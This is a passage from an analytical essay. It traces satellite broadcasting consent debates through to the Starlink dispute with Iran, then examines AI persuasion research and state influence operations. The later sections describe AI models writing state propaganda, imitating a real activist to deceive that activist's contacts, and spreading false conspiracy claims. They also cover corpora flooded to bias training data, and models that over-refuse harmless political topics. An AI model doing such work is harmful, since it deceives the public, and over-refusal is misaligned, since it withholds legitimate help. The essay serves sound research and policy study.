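The United States, Britain, West Germany, Japan, Italy and Belgium led the opposition to a consent requirement. They were willing to accept a duty to notify and consult, but they feared that a veto over satellite television would become a precedent for other media. American delegates relied on Article 19 of the Universal Declaration, since the United States had not joined the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. They also argued that requiring foreign consent would violate the First Amendment and their government's duties to broadcasters and audiences. West Germany's constitutional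 court had ruled on the treaty between the two German states, and the government took the ruling to mean that it could not let East Germany restrict West German broadcasts at will.

### How the talks failed

By 1978 the space committee was working from a draft of twelve principles, with the disputed passages in brackets. In 1981 Canada and Brazil presented a new text for a group of states that grew to sixteen. It left out the rules on content and the words "prior consent", but it still required agreement before a service could start. The Soviet Union called the text extremely useful. Western governments rejected it as a basis for negotiation and complained that it misrepresented the informal talks.

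Sweden offered a softer version that changed "shall" to "should" in the passage on agreement, listed freedom of expression and the free flow of information separately in the preamble, and held states responsible for broadcasters only as far as international law required. Several Western governments were willing to work from this. Greece then suggested that states reach agreement "as required only by international law", and the American delegation hinted that this might end the deadlock. According to Malanczuk, the Greek proposal failed because West Germany's delegates had instructions not to accept a consent requirement in any form.

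The Greek wording would have settled less than it seemed to, because Bulgaria and the United States could both have voted for it while interpreting it in opposite ways. Bulgaria argued in November 1982 that existing law already required consent, since no state could carry on an activity in another's territory without permission. The United States maintained that requiring consent went beyond existing law.

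That November the Soviet Union also announced that it had ratified the 1936 broadcasting convention, which it argued created a duty to cooperate on programme content. It said that if the new principles mentioned the free flow of information, it would insist on rules about content unless it got satisfactory wording on consultation and agreement. This suggests that one motive for the late ratification was to give Soviet diplomats something to bargain with.

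The talks collapsed on 18 November. Even then, by Malanczuk's account, most Western industrial states were inclined to compromise on the Swedish or Greek wording, partly because they thought the resolution would have little legal effect. Britain was among the few that held out. The sixteen states took their own text to the General Assembly, breaking the space committee's practice of deciding by consensus. On 10 December the Assembly adopted the text as Resolution 37/92, *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982). The vote was 107 to 13, with 13 abstentions, according to the UN's record.

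### What paragraphs 13 to 15 require

Suppose a company in Northland wants to start a satellite channel for viewers in neighbouring Southland. Paragraph 13 requires a state that intends to set up or authorise such a service to notify the receiving state "without delay", so Northland must tell Southland before it licenses the company. If Southland asks for consultations, Northland must begin them promptly. Western governments could have accepted these two duties.

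Paragraph 14 adds the condition they rejected. The service may start only after notice and any consultation, and only "on the basis of agreements and/or arrangements" that conform to the ITU's rules and the resolution's principles. If Southland consults for a year and then refuses, there is no agreement on which to base the service. Malanczuk therefore reads the paragraph as requiring prior consent, though it doesn't use the term.

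Northland's lawyers could instead argue that the reference to the ITU limits the paragraph to technical agreements, such as one on frequencies, so that Southland may object to the signal but not to the programmes. The negotiating history counts against this reading, because Greece had proposed limiting the agreements to those the law already required, and the sixteen states kept their own text. Paragraph 14 also refers to "these principles", the first of which requires respect for sovereignty and non-intervention. But that principle also mentions everyone's right to receive information, so Northland could quote it too.

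Paragraph 15 of the resolution covers overspill, the part of a satellite's signal that unavoidably lands across a border. Only the ITU's rules apply to overspill, so if Northland licenses a channel for its own citizens and the edge of the beam covers half of Southland, the resolution doesn't require Northland to get Southland's agreement. Without this exception, a small country could hardly have had satellite television, because a satellite's beam can't be made to stop at a border.

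The exception also left a loophole. The ITU's rules permitted unavoidable overspill whatever its purpose, so Northland's channel could broadcast in Southland's language all evening. East Germany objected that overspill meant for foreign viewers broke the rule against intervention, but the resolution does not treat such overspill differently. Better dishes were already letting more people watch from outside a satellite's intended area, and in 1983 the European Commission warned that a satellite might soon have more viewers outside that area than inside it.

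Southland would also have trouble enforcing its rights. Paragraph 7 sends disputes to whatever peaceful procedures the parties have agreed on, so it creates no court or arbitrator that one state could use without the other's consent. Paragraph 10 lets the states in an existing service ask each other for further consultations, but it does not cover what happens if the receiving state later wants the service to stop.

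### Why the vote bound nobody

Resolution 37/92 passed by 107 votes to 13, but it was only a recommendation. Although paragraphs 13 and 14 use "shall", the usual word for a treaty obligation, the resolution did not bind even the states that voted for it.

The resolution might still have helped to create customary law, but in 1969 the International Court of Justice held that a customary rule should rest partly on the practice of the states whose interests it specially affects. For satellite television, those were the states with satellites and large broadcasting industries, and the United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan all voted against the resolution. Most of the states that voted for it had no satellite that could broadcast abroad, so they were approving a limit on other countries while giving up little themselves.

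A treaty would have run into the same opposition. Malanczuk thinks the Soviet Union had come to prefer a resolution with a large majority to a convention that nobody ratified. This made diplomatic sense because Moscow could say that most of the world supported consent, even though it could not make any Western broadcaster seek it.

### What the ITU's 1977 plan did instead

At a conference in Geneva in January and February 1977, ITU members divided up the orbital positions and frequencies for direct satellite television everywhere except the Americas. The plan gave each state, whether or not it owned a satellite, a position, a set of channels and a coverage area that roughly matched its territory. Developing countries had insisted on this because, under the usual rule of first come, first served, richer countries could have taken the best positions before poorer countries were ready to use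 them.

The plan worked together with ITU rule 428A of 1971, which required a state designing a broadcasting satellite to reduce its radiation over other countries "to the maximum extent practicable" unless it had reached an agreement with them. The rule came close to requiring consent, though it did not mention propaganda, culture or sovereignty. A state that deliberately pointed a beam at its neighbour without an agreement would violate both the rule and the plan. The plan also made such beams impractical, because they would have needed channels assigned to other states.

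Western governments signed the plan but rejected the principle of consent. The United States, Britain and West Germany declared that signing did not mean they recognised it, and that the rules served only to prevent interference between national services. Britain then proposed that the UN drop its own negotiation, arguing that the plan had already solved the problem. The United States and West Germany agreed, but most states wanted a political principle, which engineering rules could not provide.

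The bargain was easier to accept than the Soviet draft treaty because every state got something it might want to use, and every state's own channels depended on the others keeping to their assigned places. Engineers could also measure where a beam fell, so no official had to decide whether a programme, such as a bullfight, was cultural aggression.

The plan did let governments put their own interests first. West Germany, which had rejected a consent requirement at the UN, refused to let Luxembourg have a larger coverage area. Luxembourg's commercial broadcasters already had a large foreign audience, and a wider beam would have reached many German homes. Malanczuk cites two German lawyers who thought the refusal was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to receive information across frontiers.

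### How commercial television overtook the dispute

The planners of 1977 expected home viewers to need high-powered satellites on the frequencies in the television plan. But receivers improved, and by the late 1980s a small dish could pick up medium-powered communications satellites on other frequencies. The plan did not cover those satellites.

A Luxembourg company, SES, launched one of them, Astra 1A, in December 1988. Two months later Sky Television began using it to broadcast to British homes. Sky's rival, British Satellite Broadcasting, held the official licence and used an orbital position that the plan had given to Britain. It began broadcasting in 1990 and merged with Sky later that year. The combined company kept using Astra. Luxembourg, which had failed to get a bigger beam in 1977, now had a satellite that reached much of Western Europe.

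European governments adjusted partly by agreeing among themselves. A 1989 European Community directive required each member to let in channels that another member had approved, as long as the channels met common rules on matters such as advertising and the protection of children. The members had a court to enforce the directive, and they wanted to build a common market. Neither was true of East and West Germany, or of the United States and the Soviet Union.

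The Hong Kong company STAR TV began broadcasting across much of Asia in 1991. Governments that objected acted against viewers instead of satellites. China restricted private dishes in 1993, and Iran banned them in the mid-1990s, though many Iranians put them up anyway. Governments could also pressure a broadcaster that wanted access to their market. The BBC's reporting had angered the Chinese government, and in 1994 STAR, which Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation had bought, dropped the BBC's news channel from the beam that covered China. Commercial pressure thus gave China something like the veto that Resolution 37/92 could not guarantee.

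### Starlink in Iran

Satellite internet has revived the question of consent. Starlink, a service of the American company SpaceX, connects small terminals to thousands of satellites in low orbit. Iran has never authorised the service, but people have smuggled terminals into the country, where the government filters the internet and sometimes shuts it down.

A government has a much stronger legal position against Starlink than against a foreign television channel. A television dish only receives, but a Starlink terminal also transmits, and Article 18 of the ITU's Radio Regulations requires a government licence for a transmitting station. States therefore already have a binding rule for satellite internet much like the consent rule most of them wanted for satellite television.

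Two ITU resolutions apply this rule to satellite services. Resolution 25 requires networks that serve small terminals around the world to operate only where national authorities allow it. Under Resolution 22, a government that learns of unauthorised terminals on its territory must do what it can to locate and deactivate them. Once the government reports them, the operator and the state that registered the satellites with the ITU must cooperate as far as they can to stop the transmissions. Norway registered the main Starlink system, and the United States has registered other satellites that support it.

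The Radio Regulations Board has been considering Iran's complaint about Starlink since March 2023. In October of that year, the Board asked the United States and Norway for "immediate action" to disable the terminals in Iran, according to de Selding's *International regulators ask US, Norway to 'immediately disable' Starlink service in Iran*. De Selding's *US, Norway duck issue of illicit Starlink use in Iran* reports that American and Norwegian regulators have argued that SpaceX did not authorise the use of terminals in Iran and that the user could be the Iranian government itself. That did not answer the complaint, because who owns a terminal does not affect whether it is licensed.

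*Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic*, the ITU's public record of the case, includes Norway's report that, according to SpaceX, it was not practicable to check every terminal in the world to see whether someone had carried it into a country where it was forbidden. The Board replied that the company did not have to track every terminal in advance, but had to act once a government reported a problem, and that contract terms telling customers where they could use the service were not enough. The Board also noted that Starlink had recently found and disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals in one area, so it clearly had the means to act.

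By November 2025 Norway's position was that it would not force its operator to act unless the rules explicitly required it. This position had some merit, because the Board itself had described the duty to locate and disable terminals as "implied". But Norway's reading would make Resolution 22 of little practical use in a large country, where officials cannot find every small dish. The Board also complained more than once that Iran had not described its own efforts to find the terminals.

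In March 2026 the Board found that Norway's actions "were not compliant" with the two resolutions and Article 18. Norway had sent no reply for that meeting, and the United States argued that the Board was exceeding its mandate. The Board rejected this objection but admitted that it could not suspend the system's frequency assignments over a government's failure to comply with Resolution 22. These assignments are the entries in the ITU's register that give international recognition to a network's use of particular frequencies.

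Iran asked for a suspension again that summer. The ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion du Comité du Règlement* (2026) records that the Board, whose meeting ended on 3 July, gave the same answer and repeated its requests to Norway and the United States, neither of which had responded. At the same meeting, the Board ordered the removal of a Chinese satellite network, BLMIT-1, from the register because China had not answered a request and two reminders to prove that the satellite was still operating. The Radio Regulations allow the Board to cancel registrations that nobody uses, but states have never allowed it to cancel the registration of a working network that ignores a national licensing decision.

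The technology works the same way everywhere, so politics and business probably explain why SpaceX responds to some governments and not others. Space Intel Report said in January 2026 that Uganda had got illegal terminals switched off in 24 hours. A company that hopes to sell in a country has a good reason to satisfy the regulator. SpaceX has little business to lose in Iran, and the American government has openly favoured uncensored internet access for Iranians.

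At the ITU, Iran has asked only for the shutdown of unlicensed terminals, but elsewhere its officials describe the problem as subversion. On 4 October 2026 the foreign ministry summoned Norway's ambassador and demanded that Norway obey the Board's decisions. *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, accused the United States and Israel of using the network for espionage and linked it to the unrest of January 2026. The Board does not need to judge these accusations, or whether Iran wants the terminals off to stop spies or to keep its citizens from reading the news. That makes its rule easier to apply, but it also gives a government engaged in censorship the same claim as one with an ordinary licensing complaint.

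Russia has also objected to Starlink. Sputnik's *ITU Decisions Needed Amid Interference Via Starlink in Internal Affairs* (2026) reports that Boris Vasilyev, a Russian foreign ministry official, called on 10 October for ITU decisions against using Starlink to interfere in other countries' affairs. His argument is close to the Soviet one of 1972, but Russia can now rely on a licensing rule that the Western states have accepted.

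The Board has decided to report its difficulties with Resolution 22 to the next World Radiocommunication Conference, where governments can revise the Radio Regulations. The conference will run from 18 October to 12 November 2027 in Shanghai, according to Slovenia's communications regulator (AKOS, 2026). Governments could give the Board the power to suspend a network's assignments, but they would have to persuade the United States and Norway to accept a penalty that Iran has already asked the Board to use against those two countries.

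## How does AI persuasion differ from broadcasting?

An AI model can hold a separate conversation with each person it is trying to persuade, which no radio station could do. In experiments, AI models change more minds than expert human persuaders, but the people in those experiments have agreed to talk. States use AI mostly to write posts, articles and scripts. The operations that AI developers documented in 2025 and 2026 usually reached few people, except where a broadcaster carried the material. There is good evidence that AI can persuade and that states use it, but little that states have persuaded many people with it.

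### Persuasion in experiments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with human persuaders. The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a 100-point scale. They then chatted, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI model or a human who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

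The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare and earned more if they persuaded more people. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control chats did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. AI outperformed ordinary people recruited online by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human.

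The second experiment suggests that AI's lead comes from how much it can say in a short time. AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Forty-three debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but AI still beat them by 4.1 points. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was.

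The claims did not have to be true, and participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly any more likely to suspect lying. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested deception directly. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief. Instructing it to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, but a propagandist has no reason to give that instruction. Later corrections reversed the effect, but they help only if someone knows what the target heard.

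To test whether AI could also change behaviour, Hackenburg's team compared it with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After each chat, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than changing a vote or joining a protest. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. However, the conversations that changed attitudes most were not always the ones that changed behaviour.

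Most of the effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

### Hidden persuasion over eight weeks

In those experiments, the whole conversation was about the issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to a covert operation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group had a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive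 conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The hidden persuader could act only when a user raised its subject, and most people probably do not ask a chatbot about economic policy very often. The result therefore reflects both how few chances it had and how well it argued. A pushier chatbot could raise the subject itself, but users would be more likely to notice the persuasion. Some of the 21 points may also have been temporary, as most of the effect was in the British experiments.

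AI persuasion does not seem to depend on hiding the intention to persuade. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, included a group who knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief still fell by an average of 9.1 points, and the researchers could not detect a difference between this effect and that of the standard version. Of the changes they tried, only removing the facts clearly weakened the effect. But these participants knew only that they were talking to a persuasive AI, and they might have reacted differently if a foreign government had been named as the sponsor.

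### From an experiment to a campaign

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses an older distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. Experimenters pay people to receive the message, so they measure only acceptance, whereas a campaign also has to get people to receive it.

Getting people to engage is often the harder step. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* on an American campaign that used chatbots to text voters in 2026. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and at most a fifth of those kept going for an hour or more. If a foreign ministry texted a million people with the same response rate, and all 17,000 who replied moved by 12.9 points, average opinion among the million would move by about 0.2 points.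 If the effect then faded as it did in the British experiments, about 0.03 points would remain some months later. Even these estimates are high, because many of the 17,000 would have sent only a word or two.

People who do not want to be persuaded may also resent the attempt. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), respondents in the United States and Britain found political outreach less acceptable, and more of a threat to their freedom, when it was meant to persuade them. British respondents were also less willing to take part in such outreach. A foreign government would presumably meet more resistance than a domestic party, but the study did not test this.

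The cost of getting people's attention also reduces AI's price advantage. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports an estimate by Chen's team that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people. Conventional campaigning costs about $100. The saving is much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating text would suggest.

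Tadepalli goes further and argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect on elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, but Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence compared with the low reply rate, because many things affect an election and the spending was on advertisements, not conversations.

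The chatbots that people already consult are an exception, because their users come to them for answers. Whoever controlled such a chatbot could shift a whole population's views slightly, which might matter more in a close election than strongly persuading the few people who answer a stranger's text. The covert experiment suggests that the shift would be about a point.

### What states have done with AI

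Most of the evidence on state use comes from AI companies, which can see what operators ask their models for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI reported on Chinese operations in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and on a Russian one in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Both companies use the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Material in Category One stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The scale measures how far material spread, not whether anyone believed it.

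| Traced to | What operators used AI for | Reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Scripts, posts and staff contracts for a radio station in the Central African Republic | Category Four | Anthropic |
| Russia | Articles, captions and voiceovers for state media, including Sputnik and RT | No overall rating; one Telegram post had about 2,000 views, and other material went out on air | Anthropic |
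| Russia | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Lower end of Category Three | OpenAI |
| China | Comments and images about American data centres and tariffs | No meaningful spread beyond the operation itself | OpenAI |
| Iran | Campaign plans, manuals and articles for three state-aligned institutions | Category Three | Anthropic |
| United Arab Emirates | Material for about 300 fake accounts and a front organisation | Category Three | Anthropic |

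The operation with the highest rating used AI to produce material for a radio station. Radio Lengo Songo broadcasts on FM from Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. According to investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner set it up in 2017. A Russian-speaking operator there used Claude, Anthropic's model, to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into material that read like local journalism. The operator also used it to write contracts requiring staff to be loyal to Russia, and to score their articles. The station already had listeners, which most of the other operations lacked. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 38 African countries in which radio was still the most widely used source of news.

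The fake think tank had to build its own audience. It called itself the International Burke Institute, claimed to be based in Israel and published an index of national sovereignty that favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied. The operation mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the site, and most of the posts got few views. Some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, though a follower count does not show how many people read or believed a post.

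The Iranian institutions used Claude more like office staff. It wrote manuals, designed false personas and adapted government intelligence bulletins for foreign audiences in six languages, with plans for twenty. During the war with the United States and Israel, one campaign attributed invented claims to American research institutes such as RAND and Brookings.

In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user had also asked it to edit status reports on a much larger effort. That effort used thousands of fake accounts against critics at home and abroad, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting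 malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that the operator also used other AI models. In the later Chinese campaigns on data centres and tariffs, accounts posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants and asked ChatGPT for code to automate their logins, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

Few of these operations used AI for the kind of conversation that works so well in experiments. The clearest case in Anthropic's report was run by an exiled Iranian opposition movement, the People's Mojahedin Organization. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate the activist's style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts in Iran, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. People answer someone they know, so this method gets around the problem of attracting attention, but Anthropic could not measure whether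 it changed anyone's mind.

Researchers have also found no clear evidence of fully autonomous "swarms", in which large numbers of AI accounts coordinate and adapt with little human direction. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 artificial participants, but a simulation cannot show how real people would respond. Schroeder and colleagues expect humans and AI to run operations together first. They cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no loss of credibility detected in a survey experiment.

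The companies' evidence is limited because they often stop an operation before it has built an audience, so low reach partly reflects their own intervention. They also cannot see operators who use a competitor's model or run an open-weight model on their own computers. OpenAI has a reason to publicise one of the Chinese campaigns, because it attacked data centres that OpenAI depends on. However, OpenAI's finding that the campaign had little reach does not exaggerate the threat.

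Democracies appear less often in these reports. Anthropic traces none of its nine cases to a democratic government working abroad. The best-documented case is an older operation run by STOIC, a private Israeli firm. Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024) lists Israel among the countries tied to operations that OpenAI shut down in May 2024. The New York Times reported the next month that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned STOIC to influence American lawmakers and the public over the war in Gaza, but the ministry denied it. None of the five operations in OpenAI's 2024 report rated above Category Two. The lack of newer cases does not show that democracies have avoided such operations, because most of the evidence comes from American companies, which may be less likely to investigate or expose their own government's work.

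### Which models will write state propaganda?

In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models to write posts promoting state propaganda. The benchmark uses new claims each week. One AI model scores how much harm each claim would do if it were false and widely believed, and another checks the claim against mainstream news and fact-checking sites. The researchers then sample 50 harmful claims and exclude from the scoring any that the check showed to be true. They make each request in four ways to imitate operators of differing skill.

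A separate model judges the answers. A tested model fails if its post repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse, and passes if it refuses or removes most of what makes the claim harmful. The judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 92.3% of a test set. Scores ranged from 9.3% to 91.0%, and model size did not explain the differences.

Models with middling scores behaved very differently from one another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the claim in 44.5% of its responses and toned it down in another 35.4%, but never made it worse. The weakest models, from Mistral, invented harmful details in more than 60% of their responses.

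A model can also score high partly because it avoids politics, or avoids topics that embarrass a particular government. Quelle and colleagues found that many of the safer models also refused to write about harmless political claims. Most of the Chinese models agreed to write posts about well-founded criticisms of China 55 to 78 percentage points less often than posts about comparable harmless claims. The test measures only whether a model will write a post, not whether anyone would read it.

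### Changing what chatbots say

A government can also influence what chatbots say by changing the text they learn from. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large collection of writing, much of it from the web. If state-controlled outlets produce a large share of the text in some language, the model will tend to reflect their views when it answers in that language. Waight and colleagues found this pattern in a 2026 study in *Nature*, which Quelle and colleagues summarise. Major models gave a more favourable view of a government when asked in the national language of a country with tighter control of the media. Someone could therefore get a more favourable account of their government by asking in their own language than in English.

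A government that censors its press purely for domestic reasons can have this effect without intending to. The effect is probably strongest on its own citizens and on emigrants who speak the language, not on the foreign publics that a treaty on influence operations would protect.

Other attempts may be deliberate. Some researchers suspect that the Pravda network publishes millions of articles mainly so that AI models will absorb them. No human audience could read so much, which fits that explanation but does not prove the motive or show that the tactic worked. The articles could enter the text used to train the next model, which takes months, or a chatbot could find them when it searches the web to answer a question.

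Political campaigns now do something similar in the open. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, an American group that encourages liberal candidates, said that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it shows how hard it would be to ban the practice. A foreign ministry is doing ordinary public relations when it publishes accurate pages under its own name in a form that chatbots can easily use, but it is running a covert operation if it publishes the same text through a hundred fake local newspapers. A chatbot that uses the text may not tell its users which of these it came from.

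### Radio and AI compared

Radio stations usually named themselves. Governments sometimes hid the sponsor, as the United States did when it funded Radio Liberty through the CIA, but the signal still came from a transmitter that engineers could try to locate. AI-written text carries no such trace, and it can appear under the name of a local journalist or an ordinary citizen. An AI operation can also be overt, and the conspiracy experiment suggests that admitting the intent to persuade need not make it much less effective.

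Everyone who tuned in to a broadcast heard the same programme, so the target government could record it, complain about it and answer it. A conversation with an AI is different for each person, and often only the user and the operator have a copy. It is also more persuasive than a fixed message. Simon describes a British study of more than 42,000 participants in which conversations were 41 to 52% more effective than single written messages. Tailoring the argument to the person's background added little, so the advantage may come from the AI's ability to answer objections. So far, though, most documented influence operations have published posts and articles that anyone can collect.

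A broadcaster needed transmitters, engineers and staff who spoke the audience's language, but once the station was on the air, reaching another listener cost nothing. With AI, the writing costs almost nothing and the main expense is finding an audience. One person in rural Bangladesh, whom Anthropic could not link to any government, used Claude to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting an ousted party. Anthropic found no sign that this material spread beyond the accounts that posted it.

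Private operators are harder to control than in the days of radio. The 1936 convention covered private stations through their licences, but a marketing firm needs no licence to run fake newspapers. Anthropic traced about 70 of them to LKM, a French advertising agency whose political line varied with the client. Together they had at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Anthropic found no evidence that a government was directing the agency, but a government could hire such a firm and deny any connection. The companies that make the models are also private, and they decide what their models will write and which users to ban.

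An AI tool has a much wider range of ordinary uses than a powerful transmitter aimed at a neighbouring country. A transmitter could carry concerts as well as propaganda, but a foreign-language service at least revealed its intended audience. An operator in Kenya used the same set of instructions to praise a government minister and to advertise shops. The model used to raise money for Save the Children could have produced equally fluent arguments for a foreign government.

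Target governments could jam a radio signal, at great expense and with uneven results. AI text arrives through the same websites and apps people use for everything else, so a government that blocks those channels also cuts off its citizens' ordinary news and conversation. Developers can instead deny access to the operators who use their models for propaganda. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia and Anthropic blocks it from Iran, but operators in both countries got around this with software that hides their location. Some return after a ban, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists one operation, "Stop News", as a repeat offender. No developer can ban someone who runs an open-weight model privately. A target government would then have to ask social media platforms to remove what the model wrote, and many of them are foreign companies with no duty to help.

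## What do international law and current diplomacy already say about influence operations?

International law forbids states from coercing one another and makes incitement to genocide a crime. It does not clearly forbid a government from secretly persuading foreign voters, even with lies. Russia and China have promoted broader rules since 2009, but Western governments have rejected them on the grounds that they would allow censorship. The UN's main meetings on AI in 2026 produced no rule on influence operations.

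### When does influence become coercion?

The most relevant binding rule is the ban on intervention, a rule of customary law that applies to every state. The International Court of Justice gave it its modern form in 1986, when it ruled against the United States for supporting the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. An unlawful intervention has to concern something a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and it has to use coercion. Elections meet the first condition, so arguments about influence operations are nearly always about whether they are coercive.

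A threat changes what will happen to a state if it refuses, but voters who want something different after hearing an argument have still made a choice. Lies are a harder case, because deceived voters may choose something they would have rejected had they known the facts. Even so, international law tends to treat deceit and coercion as different wrongs. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, for example, has one article on treaties obtained by fraud and two on those obtained by coercion.

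The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its *Feasibility study on the possible elaboration of a legal instrument* (2026) accepts that influence is unlawful intervention only if it reaches the threshold of coercion. Governments disagree about where that threshold lies. The following views come from *Prohibition of intervention*, a compilation by the CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia.

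| Government | View |
|---|---|
| Canada (2022) | Persuasion and propaganda are not coercion |
| Czech Republic (2024) | Propaganda is not intervention, unless it breaks another rule such as the ban on inciting genocide |
| Denmark (2023) | Influencing a state's voluntary actions is not enough |
| Norway (2021) | Persuasion is lawful, but hacking and leaking confidential material to alter an election result is not |
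| Germany (2021) | Disinformation may qualify if it incites riots that seriously disrupt an election |
| Austria (2024) | Large disinformation campaigns may qualify if they are meant to force a state to change its behaviour |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Disinformation about candidates, polls or the vote itself may qualify |
| Iran (2020) | Mass messages to voters to affect the result qualify |

American and British officials have given only clear-cut examples of unlawful election interference. Wheatley's *Cyber Operations Targeting Democracy* quotes the State Department's legal adviser in 2016 and Britain's Attorney General in 2018, who both regarded manipulating or altering another country's election results as a breach of international law. That clearly covers hacking the vote count, but it is less clear whether they also meant changing the result by changing voters' minds.

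Lipovský (2024) argues in *Suitability of the Principle of Non-Intervention to Regulate Cyber Information Operations* that a covert online campaign can be coercive. Coercion does not require force, since governments widely agree that hacking an election count is unlawful even though no force is used. It does not have to succeed either, because otherwise a state that resisted would lose the protection of the rule against intervention. It is harder to show that coercion can work indirectly through voters, because the offender has to override the will of the state, while an online campaign acts on private citizens.

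In the Nicaragua case, the Court refused to treat an embargo and the withdrawal of aid as intervention. Lipovský argues that indirect pressure without force may still count, because the Court spent only one sentence on the issue and because choosing whom to trade with is different from interfering with how another country fills its government. But Lipovský admits that this conclusion is still rather theoretical, since governments have not confirmed it in their actions or statements.

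### A covert AI campaign before an election

Suppose Northland's intelligence service runs 5,000 AI personas that pose as citizens of Southland and chat with voters there in the month before an election. Whether this is an unlawful intervention depends on what the personas tell voters.

If they argue for the opposition and keep to the facts, most of the governments in the table would probably not call it intervention, even though Northland is hiding its role. Iran would, because its position covers mass messages to voters, true or false.

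If the personas falsely claim that Southland's prime minister takes bribes, Austria and Costa Rica might call it intervention, while Canada and Denmark probably would not. Austria gives the similar example of a disinformation campaign about corruption that brings down a government. It also considers it lawful for officials of one state to criticize another openly. A court that followed Austria might therefore have to decide whether the prime minister really took bribes.

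The case that the operation is coercive is much stronger if the personas tell people in opposition districts that voting has moved to the following day. Anyone who believes this loses their vote, whichever party they prefer. One of New Zealand's examples of a possible breach is depriving a significant part of the electorate of the ability to vote, and Germany mentions dissuading large groups from voting.

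AI's unusual persuasiveness probably makes little legal difference. In the British experiments, fewer than half of the people who opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, so it would be hard to argue that such a conversation took away anyone's freedom to decide.

Democracies might also break the stricter versions of the rule. New Zealand believes that a prolonged disinformation campaign might be an unlawful intervention if it significantly undermines another state's public health efforts in a pandemic. In June 2024 Reuters reported that the American military had used at least 300 fake accounts in 2020 and 2021 to turn Filipinos against China's Covid vaccine. Whether that broke the rule would depend on how much harm it did and whether the military meant to take control of health policy away from the Philippine government, which is not obviously the same as discrediting a rival's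 vaccine.

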